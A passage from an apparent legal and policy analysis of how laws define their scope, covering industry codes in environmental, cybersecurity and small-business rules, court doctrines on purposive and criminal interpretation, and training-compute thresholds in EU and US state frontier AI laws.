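| Dioxins | More than 0.1 gram |

Each condition makes up for a weakness in another. Congress could put all of manufacturing on the original list without overwhelming the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with forms, because a bakery that uses no toxic chemicals in bulk never reaches the reporting quantity. The industry code spares dentists, schools and shops from having to add up their chemicals, and the headcount does the same for small workshops. The headcount is based on hours worked, with 20,000 hours a year counting as ten full-time employees. Contractors' hours count too, so a plant cannot get below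 the limit by replacing its staff with temporary workers.

The unit is also hard to manipulate. A facility is everything on one site, or on adjoining sites, under common ownership or control, so a factory split into two companies on paper still counts as one facility. A facility with several establishments, such as a mine with a smelter beside it, is in a listed industry if its listed establishments produce more than half of the total value, or if one of them produces more than any other establishment on the site. Companies work out their own codes, as they did for CFIUS, but a chemical plant is much easier to classify than a company that designs chips or trains models. A company would also gain less from a false answer, because the law requires covered facilities to publish information but does not order them to cut their emissions.

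The inventory has therefore wrongly included only a modest amount, but it has missed much more. Its original list covered only manufacturing codes, so the public database lacked metal mines for a decade. EPA added them, along with coal mines, some power plants and several other industries, in a rule that took effect for 1998. Metal mining has since reported larger releases than any other industry, and much of that material is rock containing metals that the mines move and leave on site.

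The quantity thresholds also leave gaps because they apply to each chemical separately. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds each of five solvents may have nothing to report, although it handles more in total than a plant that uses 11,000 pounds of one.

Congress gave EPA two ways to close such gaps without a new law. The agency can add or remove industry codes to better fit the law's purpose. It can also name an individual facility, taking into account the toxicity of its chemicals, its history of releases and how close it is to where people live. In December 2021, EPA used this second power to cover 29 commercial sterilization plants that fell outside the listed industries. The plants treat medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. A statute that relied on codes alone would have left them out until someone added their whole industry to the list.

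An AI law could copy this structure and set its threshold in training operations instead of pounds, but the industry codes would exclude few companies that the threshold had not already excluded. The inventory's codes are useful because millions of businesses handle some chemicals and would otherwise have to keep count. Few businesses need to be spared from counting training operations, because a company that comes near 10^26 has spent a great deal of money on computing and knows it. Adding a code would also create a way to dispute whether the remaining companies were covered.

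### Cybersecurity in the EU

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines some sectors by industry code and others by description. It requires organizations in the listed sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Most of its duties apply only to organizations with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million, but it covers a few kinds of organization, such as operators of the internet's address system, at any size.

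The directive identifies several kinds of manufacturer by their division in NACE, the EU's industry classification: computer, electronic and optical products (26), electrical equipment (27), machinery (28), motor vehicles (29) and other transport equipment (30). It defines cloud and data center providers by what they do. A cloud computing service gives customers on-demand remote access to a pool of shared computing resources that can grow or shrink. A data center service provides buildings for housing, connecting and running computer equipment, along with power and cooling.

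Division numbers are easy to check, but they bring in everything that statisticians grouped together. Division 26 includes watches and clocks, and division 30 includes bicycles, so a bicycle factory with 60 employees is subject to the same directive as an aircraft manufacturer. The directive also leaves out division 24, which contains steelmaking, so a steelworks is outside the manufacturing category however much the economy depends on it.

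The functional definitions are better targeted, and they ignore a firm's main business. An online retailer that rents out spare computing capacity is a cloud provider under NIS2 even if statistical agencies classify it as a retailer. The definitions still need interpretation in borderline cases. Under the directive's recitals, data center services do not include data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trained models in its own data center would therefore not be a data center provider, while a firm that rented out identical machines would be.

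Companies have less room to choose their NACE code under NIS2 than the codes' reputation suggests. The law covers businesses that carry out "any of the economic activities" in a listed division, so a conglomerate that earns most of its money from property is covered if it also makes electrical equipment and is large enough. The CFIUS industry condition similarly depended on activity. This approach removes the advantage of picking a convenient primary code, but it also covers firms for which the listed activity is a sideline. Firms mostly identify themselves to national authorities, which then have to find those that do not.

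### Small-business contracts and changing codes

No agency relies on industry codes more heavily than the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which sets a size limit for each industry. Firms under the limit can get government-backed loans and compete for "set-aside" contracts, which larger firms cannot bid for. The SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), the August proposal to move to broader codes, reports limits for 978 industries and 18 exceptions. Most limits are based on annual receipts or number of employees.

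By law, a small business must not be "dominant in its field of operation". The SBA uses NAICS codes to group firms into fields, but the codes are poorly suited to this because they sort firms by production method. The agency interprets "field" as a market, meaning a set of goods or services and the area in which firms compete to sell them. The SBA itself has found some of the resulting errors. Its earlier method set very low size limits for farms because most farms are small. But farms compete in national markets, so many that were far from dominant did not count as small.

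Including too many firms is the more persistent problem, partly because the SBA is reluctant to lower limits. In the review that ended in 2023, its analysis suggested that 492 limits could be lowered, but the agency lowered none, citing the pandemic. The 2026 analysis recommends decreases for 45 industries, and the agency again proposes none. Gypsum manufacturers would keep a limit of 1,500 employees, although the analysis suggests 700. The SBA argues that firms losing small status would lose loans and contracts, and might close or sell themselves to larger rivals. That concern is reasonable, but it means an industry's limit can end up higher than the evidence supports, but not lower.

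Firms cannot choose their own code, at least for government contracts. The contracting officer picks the code that best describes the work, and a bidder must qualify as small under that code. Bidders can challenge the choice before the SBA's hearing office. When a firm applies for a loan, the SBA looks at its primary industry and weighs receipts, employees and costs together, so the firm has less room to pick the most favorable measure.

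The 2026 proposal would use four- and five-digit codes, replacing nearly a thousand limits with 338. This would also make the limits less sensitive to revisions of NAICS. The SBA updates its table whenever a new edition of NAICS appears, and the July 2026 recommendations for the 2027 edition would merge 46 industries and split two others. The U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce counts 1,639 women-owned firms that hold federal contracts in those 48 industries.

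When industries merge, the Chamber says, the new code takes the highest size limit of the group. Makers of custom architectural millwork, such as fitted wooden paneling, now have a limit of 500 employees and would join office furniture makers at 1,100. A millwork firm with 900 employees would then count as small, and a firm with 40 would have to compete against it for contracts reserved for small businesses. This would happen because statisticians revised their categories, without anyone deciding that the larger firm needed help.

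Splitting a code could do more damage. The government may reserve contracts for women-owned businesses only in industries on an SBA list, which is based on studies of where such firms are underrepresented. The recommendations would split two codes on that list, 516210 (which includes streaming services and social networks) and 532289 (which covers some consumer goods rental), into new codes that are not on it. The Chamber says eligibility would not transfer automatically and there is no way to request a transfer, so the firms would lose their eligibility without any change in what they do. It also worries that merging industries will end the separate statistics that justify a place on the list, just as the next study is due around 2027.

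The Chamber was campaigning for comments, and the SBA could remove the danger the Chamber described by announcing that the new codes inherit the old ones' status. The SBA's broader size limits would not remove the danger, because they affect only who counts as small. But they would make the millwork merger irrelevant to size limits, because millwork and office furniture already share the five-digit code 33721 and would have a common limit whatever happened to their six-digit codes.

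EPA faced a larger version of the problem in 2006, when it moved the Toxics Release Inventory from SIC codes to NAICS and wanted the same facilities to keep reporting. It had to rebuild the list of covered industries by hand. The list includes newspaper publishers because SIC counted publishing as manufacturing and NAICS does not. It also includes 541715, the research code that an AI laboratory might carry, but with a written restriction to facilities that mainly do research on guided missiles and spacecraft. SIC had classified those facilities with the factories that build the missiles and spacecraft.

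## Can a code be read broadly, in line with what the law was meant to do?

Several gaps in those programs, such as the missing metal mines, arose because officials had to apply each code as the statisticians wrote it. A legislature could try to avoid such gaps by telling officials to read a cited code in light of the law's purpose. For example, an AI statute might cover companies in 541715, the research code, and direct the regulator to interpret that listing so as to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whatever code a company had reported.

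This purposive reading would have advantages. Firms already put a code on their tax returns, so a small business could get a first idea of whether the law concerned it without learning what a FLOP is. The title of 541715 mentions no training method, so it would not go out of date as MTOPS did. Reading the code by purpose would also discourage relabelling. The hypothetical developer with three sites could lose its research code by moving its sales staff into the research office, but a regulator could ignore the move because the same people would still be training the same models. The regulator could also excuse the startup that trains a model to recognize plant diseases.

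Lawmakers do not seem to have used industry codes to define the most general AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions of these models into five types, based on a written description, a numerical threshold, the context of use, designation by a public authority, or the kind of content the system produces. None is based on an industry code. The best evidence on how courts read codes in light of a law's purpose comes from a dispute over muddy water in Oregon.

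### Logging roads

The US Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge pollution into navigable waters from a "point source", such as a pipe or a ditch. In 1987 Congress exempted most stormwater but kept the requirement for stormwater "associated with industrial activity", a phrase it did not define. An EPA rule defined it as a discharge "directly related to manufacturing, processing or raw materials storage areas at an industrial plant". The rule also listed the facilities that EPA considered industrial, including those in SIC 24, Lumber and Wood Products, which covers logging.

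Georgia-Pacific and other companies were cutting timber in the Tillamook State Forest. Rainwater ran off two logging roads into ditches and culverts and then into rivers, carrying dirt and crushed gravel that can harm fish. In 2006 the Northwest Environmental Defense Center sued the companies and Oregon officials for discharging without permits. The trial court dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court for the region reversed, holding that the reference to SIC 24 in EPA's rule unambiguously made the runoff industrial. EPA disagreed, saying it had cited SIC 24 to regulate traditional industrial sources such as sawmills.

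In *Decker v. Northwest Environmental Defense Center* (2013), seven of the eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices accepted EPA's view. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, relied on the words around the code. The rule covered "facilities" and the SIC manual described "establishments", and both words suggest sites more permanent than a timber harvest. The runoff also had to be directly related to manufacturing, processing or storage "at an industrial plant", and EPA could reasonably conclude that the roads served only the harvesting of raw materials. Logging could therefore be a listed industry while some of its runoff stayed outside the rule. The environmental group objected that the rule covered mines, landfills and large construction sites, which are also outdoors. The Court answered that EPA could reasonably see those as more permanent and closer to traditional industry.

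Apart from the wording, the majority relied on the fact that EPA had never changed its position, which the Congressional Research Service's *Whether Logging Road Runoff Requires a Clean Water Act Permit* also calls long-standing. It also reasoned that Oregon already had detailed rules on runoff from logging roads, which federal permits might have duplicated.

Justice Scalia, the lone dissenter on this issue, thought the code settled the matter. SIC 24 includes an industry called "Logging", defined as cutting timber, and the manual lists "Logs" as an example of its products. EPA had excluded one small part of SIC 24, the makers of wooden kitchen cabinets and bathroom vanities, so it could have excluded logging too. If it had wanted to cover only sawmills, it could have cited their own group, 242. The SIC manual uses "establishments" for businesses of every kind, not only factories, and its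 logging entry includes producing wood chips in the field.

Scalia read "at an industrial plant" as limiting only the last item before it, raw materials storage areas. Similarly, a law against owning a grenade launcher or a shotgun with a barrel shorter than 12 inches bans grenade launchers with barrels of any length. On Scalia's reading, the rule covered manufacturing wherever it happened, including logging, which the SIC classes as manufacturing. He also objected more broadly that EPA wanted its intentions to count even where the text contradicted them.

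Scalia had the better argument about what SIC 24 includes. The majority relied mostly on the separate requirement of a direct link to an industrial plant, which did not come from the code. It therefore used purpose and context to read the code more narrowly than the code's own definition. An AI regulator with a purposive clause could likewise read a code more broadly or more narrowly. A regulator that wanted to do less could read 541715 as meant for laboratories with benches and instruments, and leave out an office full of programmers.

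Three days before the Supreme Court heard the case, EPA amended the rule to cover only four activities within the logging group: rock crushing, gravel washing, log sorting and log storage. It kept the code and added a description of what it wanted to regulate, much as it had done with missile research in the toxics inventory.

In the same month as *Decker*, a federal court in California considered another attempt to read the same rule broadly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Citizen Suit Watch* (2013), an environmental group sued the utility Pacific Gas & Electric over 31 yards and service centers where it stored vehicles, equipment and supplies. The group accepted that the utility belonged in SIC 49, which the rule did not list. It argued that the work at the yards was industrial, so codes that the rule did list "can and should be applied" to them. The court found this reading plausible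 but ruled for the utility, because neither EPA nor the state regulator read the rule that way and neither was a party to the case. In both disputes, the agency's view prevailed over a private group's broader one.

### Who decides what a code means

Courts now give federal agencies less room to interpret their own rules than EPA had in 2013. In *Decker*, the Court relied on *Auer* deference, named after a 1997 case, under which judges accepted an agency's reading of its own rule unless it was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the rule. The majority noted that the reading did not have to be the best one.

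In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) kept the doctrine but limited it. A judge must first consider the rule's text, structure, history and purpose, and may defer to the agency's reading only if the rule is still "genuinely ambiguous" and the reading is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* explains that a judge should also defer only if the reading is the agency's official position, draws on its substantive expertise, and reflects its fair and considered judgment.

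The expertise condition could be a problem for an AI regulator that read a code broadly. Its staff might know a great deal about AI models, but statisticians wrote the definition of 541715, so a company could reasonably argue that the regulator had no special insight into what the code meant.

If Congress wrote a code into the statute itself, with a clause saying to read it in line with the law's purpose, judges would decide for themselves how broadly to read it, because *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. A consistent agency view could influence them but would not bind them. Congress would do better to give the agency express power to add codes or name individual companies, as it did for EPA in the toxics law, than to tell it to read the existing codes broadly.

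A court might rule differently in *Decker* under these decisions. The appeals court and Scalia both thought the rule clearly covered logging, and a judge who agreed with them would now have no reason to consult EPA's interpretation. But the majority's argument about the industrial plant might still persuade a court on its merits.

Readings based on purpose can also change when the administration changes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld efficiency standards for gas furnaces and water heaters. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* reports that gas associations had accused the lower court of deferring to the Energy Department despite *Loper Bright*. The justices did not decide that question, but sent the case back because the government now thought its earlier reading of the law was too narrow. Companies covered by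 a broadly read code would face the same uncertainty after each election.

The law on deference is still changing. In October 2026 the Supreme Court considered whether trial judges must accept the US Sentencing Commission's interpretation of its own guidelines. Buehler (2026) reports in *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* that Justice Gorsuch feared such a requirement would blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, though the other justices seemed less worried.

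### Fair notice and criminal penalties

A broad reading is hardest to defend when breaking the law is a crime. Due process requires a criminal law to give fair notice, meaning ordinary people must be able to tell what it forbids. A court can strike down a law as void for vagueness if it doesn't give fair notice, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide whom it covers. The rule of lenity is a milder protection. If serious doubt about a criminal law's meaning remains after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court adopts the reading that favors the defendant.

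*McBoyle v. United States* (1931) shows how this affects an open-ended list. A federal law made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined motor vehicles to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A jury convicted William McBoyle over a stolen airplane that went from Illinois to Oklahoma. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, even though an airplane fits those words and stealing one does much the same harm as stealing a car. It reasoned that the wording would make most people think of vehicles that travel on land, and that people deserve fair warning in language they understand.

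The Court went further in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for certain crimes, such as burglary and arson, or for any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court struck down the "otherwise" clause as too vague. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, and after years of cases courts still had no stable answer. An AI law that sent people to prison for activities "posing similar risks" to those of a listed industry would invite the same challenge. The Court suggested that a standard based on what the defendant actually did would be much safer from such a challenge.

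Some state AI laws already include criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. A Tennessee bill, SB 1493, would make it a crime to train a whole category of companion chatbots, according to a critical article in National Law Review. California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of business than in criminal law.

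But lenity can spread from the criminal parts of a statute to the civil ones, since courts prefer to give the same words one meaning. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a gun manufacturer disputed a $200 tax on a pistol it had packaged with a kit for converting it into a rifle. The justices in the lead opinion resolved the doubt in the company's favor because violating the same statute could be a crime. Adding a criminal offense to an AI law could therefore lead courts to read its scope more narrowly, even for reporting duties.

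### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

American drug law has combined a list with a broad clause for 40 years, even though the penalties are severe. A list of banned chemicals is easy to evade by altering a molecule. The Federalist Society's *McFadden v. United States* describes how Stephen McFadden checked that "bath salts", a group of stimulant drugs, were not illegal and sold them until he learned that they were on the list. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Federal Analogue Act) allows prosecution in such cases by treating an unlisted substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and is similar enough to a drug on one of the two most restricted lists.

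The Act requires a substance's chemical structure to be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. The substance must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The government accepted in McFadden's case that it had to prove both.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up", and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store paid $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. Some labels used language from the Act, stating that the contents were "not for human consumption". A jury convicted McFadden on nine counts.

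In June 2015 the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment because the trial judge had not fully told the jury what McFadden had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and knew it had the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict.

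Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that some people take to get high, and Roberts challenged readers to say which one the law controls. (It is hydrocodone.)

McFadden had also argued that a weaker knowledge requirement would make the Act unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that the Act was not ambiguous, and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness anyway because it narrows the offense and limits prosecutors' discretion. Similarity is still hard to judge. NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a summary of a brief by defense lawyers, reports that courts used markedly different tests for similarity and that scientists agreed on none.

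The Analogue Act shows that a broad clause can survive in criminal law, but an industry code would be a weak basis for one. Chemists can compare the structures of two molecules, even if they disagree about how similar the two must be, but an industry code has no such structure. An activity could be "substantially similar" to 541715 because it employs scientists, produces new knowledge or uses a lot of computing, and each test would cover different companies. The knowledge requirement would also be harder to apply, because a developer knows what its staff do, but federal agencies might disagree about whether that work is "in substance" research.

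An early draft of California's SB 1047 came closer to the Analogue Act. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes a May 2024 version that covered a model if it was trained with enough computing power that its developer could expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Common benchmarks would have measured performance. The final bill replaced this wording with thresholds for operations and cost. People would have argued over which benchmarks counted, but they would at least have been comparing two models with test scores.

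A similarity clause also keeps the mistakes in its list. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and included "copies or duplicates thereof, in any caliber", according to a passage quoted in the comments on *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, an online post that criticizes proposals to ban whatever AI could cause human extinction. Another commenter objected that the ban depended largely on a weapon's appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Including copies of the named guns did not extend the ban to those rifles. Likewise, extending code 541715 to similar activities would still start from the wrong group of companies.

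### European courts and tax authorities

Reading a law by its purpose is ordinary practice in the EU. The Court of Justice considers a provision's wording, objectives and context, and EU law as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applies this approach to incident reporting. The Act's definition of an incident was written with AI systems in mind, but developers of general-purpose models also have reporting duties. The paper argues that relying only on the wording could defeat the Act's purpose. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for those developers, also calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI is developing so quickly.

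The EU Court of Justice read a scope rule broadly in *Google Spain* (2014). Google argued that it was not the "controller" of personal data on other people's web pages, because it indexed those pages without distinguishing personal data from anything else. The Court held that Google was a controller, partly because leaving search engines out would undermine the law's aim of protecting people effectively.

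Courts can read a word like "controller" broadly, but a number such as "division 26" leaves less room because it refers to a closed set of activities in an official manual. A European court could include borderline activities in that division, but it could hardly include a steelworks. EU law also protects legal certainty and does not let courts extend criminal liability by analogy, so the limits on reading criminal laws broadly resemble the American ones.

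Tax law offers a closer model for dealing with relabelling, through general anti-avoidance rules. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that lack genuine commercial reasons if a main purpose is to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law. Under a 2010 American statute, a transaction subject to the "economic substance" doctrine must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax reason for it. Britain's 2013 rule is narrower, applying only to arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

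An AI law could borrow this approach and ignore any reorganization that a developer carried out mainly to escape the law. That would probably deal with the developer that moved its sales staff into the research office only to avoid the law. It would do little about a developer that rented its computing from a cloud provider, because many companies do this for ordinary commercial reasons. It would do nothing about one that had always reported itself as a software publisher, because anti-avoidance rules restore a duty that someone has avoided, and that company would never have had one.

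### A clause for frontier AI

A drafter who wanted both the code and a broad reading might write that an act covers "establishments classified in NAICS 541715 and any activity that in substance develops frontier AI". The table applies this clause, and each half of it alone, to five companies.

| Company | 541715 only | 541715 "and any activity that in substance develops frontier AI" | "Any activity that in substance develops frontier AI" only |
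|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory with a research code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Frontier developer coded as a software publisher | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bank that trains a frontier model for its own use | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup with a research code that trains a plant disease model | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Fusion energy laboratory with a research code | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

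The last two columns differ only for the plant disease startup and the fusion laboratory, which the law has no reason to cover. The phrase about substance covers all three frontier developers by itself, so the code only adds these two by mistake. Replacing "and any activity that" with "that" would require both conditions. The law would then no longer cover the startup and the fusion laboratory, but it would also miss the software publisher and the bank, and a developer could avoid the law by changing its code.

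A regulator could use the act's purpose to excuse the fusion laboratory, as EPA excused the logging roads. That would be fairly safe legally, since the laboratory is unlikely to complain about a lack of notice. But the regulator would decide on the exception by asking whether the laboratory developed frontier AI, which is the test in the other half of the clause.

"Frontier AI" therefore needs a definition, and "in substance" does not supply one. Under the survey of twenty jurisdictions, merely naming a term such as "foundation model" does not count as a definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the idea that should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. If the act counted training operations, as SB 53 does, "in substance" would have a narrower, clearer use. A developer that split one training run among three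 subsidiaries, each below the limit, would still have trained one model, and a court could add up the subsidiaries' operations without stretching the meaning of any word.

The code could still help the regulator find companies. The act could require every business that reports code 541715 to state each year whether it trains models above the threshold, with a penalty for false answers. This would cost little per firm, and the code would not determine who had safety duties. But the forms would go to many physics and engineering laboratories and miss the software publisher and the bank. The regulator would have to require the same statement from companies in other industries, or ask cloud providers and chip sellers who their largest customers were. Treasury came to a similar conclusion about foreign investment in 2020, when it replaced its industry codes with a test based on export licensing.

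## How do laws use training compute to decide which AI is covered?

Treasury replaced its industry codes with export lists, but most AI models are not on those lists. Legislators who want to regulate the most powerful models have therefore usually based coverage on the number of operations used to train them. The EU and three American states now have laws that do this.

### Estimating a training run

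A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take a developer that trains a model for 90 days on 16,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second (roughly an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers), at 40% utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

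16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is five times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and half the usual American threshold of 10^26. A training run on the same chips would reach the EU threshold after about 18 days and the American one after about 181 days.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a LawAI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's rating is more like the car's speed, and a slow car can still travel far. The old supercomputer controls used a measure of speed, MTOPS, and clusters of weak chips escaped the limit. Training compute adds up the work of every chip, so a cluster of weak chips cannot escape a compute threshold in the same way.

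Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers for outsiders to know. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) leaves it out of a simplified example in which one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40% utilization the figure would be about 7.5 × 10^19. An error of that size would not matter for most models, but it can for those near a threshold. If the developer above had used 32,000 chips, its total would be 9.95 × 10^25 at 40% utilization and 1.02 × 10^26 at 41%, so one percentage point would determine whether American state laws applied.

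The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, without using hardware figures. A language model of the usual design needs about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every token, or word fragment, that it trains on. Two process the token, and four calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of training text would take about 5 × 10^25 operations, the same as the 90-day run.

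Heim and Koessler prefer this second method. They acknowledge that no standard exists, but consider the details unimportant because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, developers would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, so a 30% error equals only a couple of months of growth. This is a good reason not to worry about precision when choosing a threshold, but it helps less when a company's legal duties depend on whether its chips were busy 40% or 41% of the time.

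### The rules in December 2026

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Companies had to tell the government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the models and what they found when they tested them for dangerous behavior. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. These figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the order's 10^26 threshold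 as still the reference point for most state bills.

The table gives the rules now in force, the state laws about to take effect and the main federal bill.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What else must be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 (a guideline) | The model can generate language, images or video and do a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
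| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 (a presumption) | The model is general-purpose; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, modified models | More than one third of the original model's training compute (a guideline) | Another company made the original | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
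| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The model is a general-purpose "foundation model" | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 | As in California, with a link to New York; university research is exempt | As in California, but with faster incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
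| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California, with disclosure statements and yearly outside audits for large developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A compute threshold that officials could raise | Thresholds for revenue and spending | A published safety framework, incident reports, outside review |
| Treasury rule on outbound investment | More than 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data: ban. More than 10^23: notice | An American is investing in a Chinese AI developer; some intended uses trigger the rule at any level of compute | The investor must stay out or notify Treasury |

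In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but it may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has a great many users. The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, not from the Act. Exceeding it indicates that a model is general-purpose only if the model can also do many kinds of task. A model that only transcribes speech would be outside the rules for general-purpose models even at 10^24.

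The three state laws define a frontier model in almost identical words. It must be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. It must also have been trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations, which work on whole numbers, prevents a developer from escaping the law by changing the number format.

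California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. The original act used compute to decide which developers counted as large, and the amendment replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

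Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, disclosure statements begin in January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the state about serious incidents, even if the company earns less than $500 million. CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developers earn at least that much, but the revenue test only determines which developers have heavier duties.

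In May 2026, only three models were listed above the American threshold of 10^26 by Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS that estimates training compute from outside the companies: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heavier duties apply but the state laws do not. Mondaq reports a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which assumes that developers will keep spending on ever larger training runs.

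Congress has not passed a compute threshold. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the other lead sponsor, refers to thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The sponsors emphasize spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to research and development budgets will spare smaller firms.

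The bill grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

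Other federal measures differ on whether to count operations. A 2025 Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI would apply to developers that start a training run above 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would use a model's capabilities instead. Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing program in 2026, also has no compute threshold. Mondaq reports that the order leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency.

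The Treasury rule on outbound investment, which took effect in January 2025, uses compute in the most elaborate way. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain technologies. For AI, it sets both compute thresholds and a list of intended uses, and either can be enough. An American may not invest in a Chinese company's AI system if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the company intends it for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. The second condition covers systems such as a drone targeting program, which might need very little compute. Otherwise, if training took between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, the investor may go ahead but must notify Treasury. The same duty applies below 10^23 if the company intends the system for purposes such as hacking tests or controlling robots.

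### What counts toward the total

Training a modern model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, and reinforcement learning adjusts it by rewarding good answers. Developers may also use an existing model to write new training material, known as synthetic data, and they abandon some runs that go wrong.

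| Stage | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts if its purpose is to improve the model before release | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | No mention |
| Abandoned runs | No mention | No mention |

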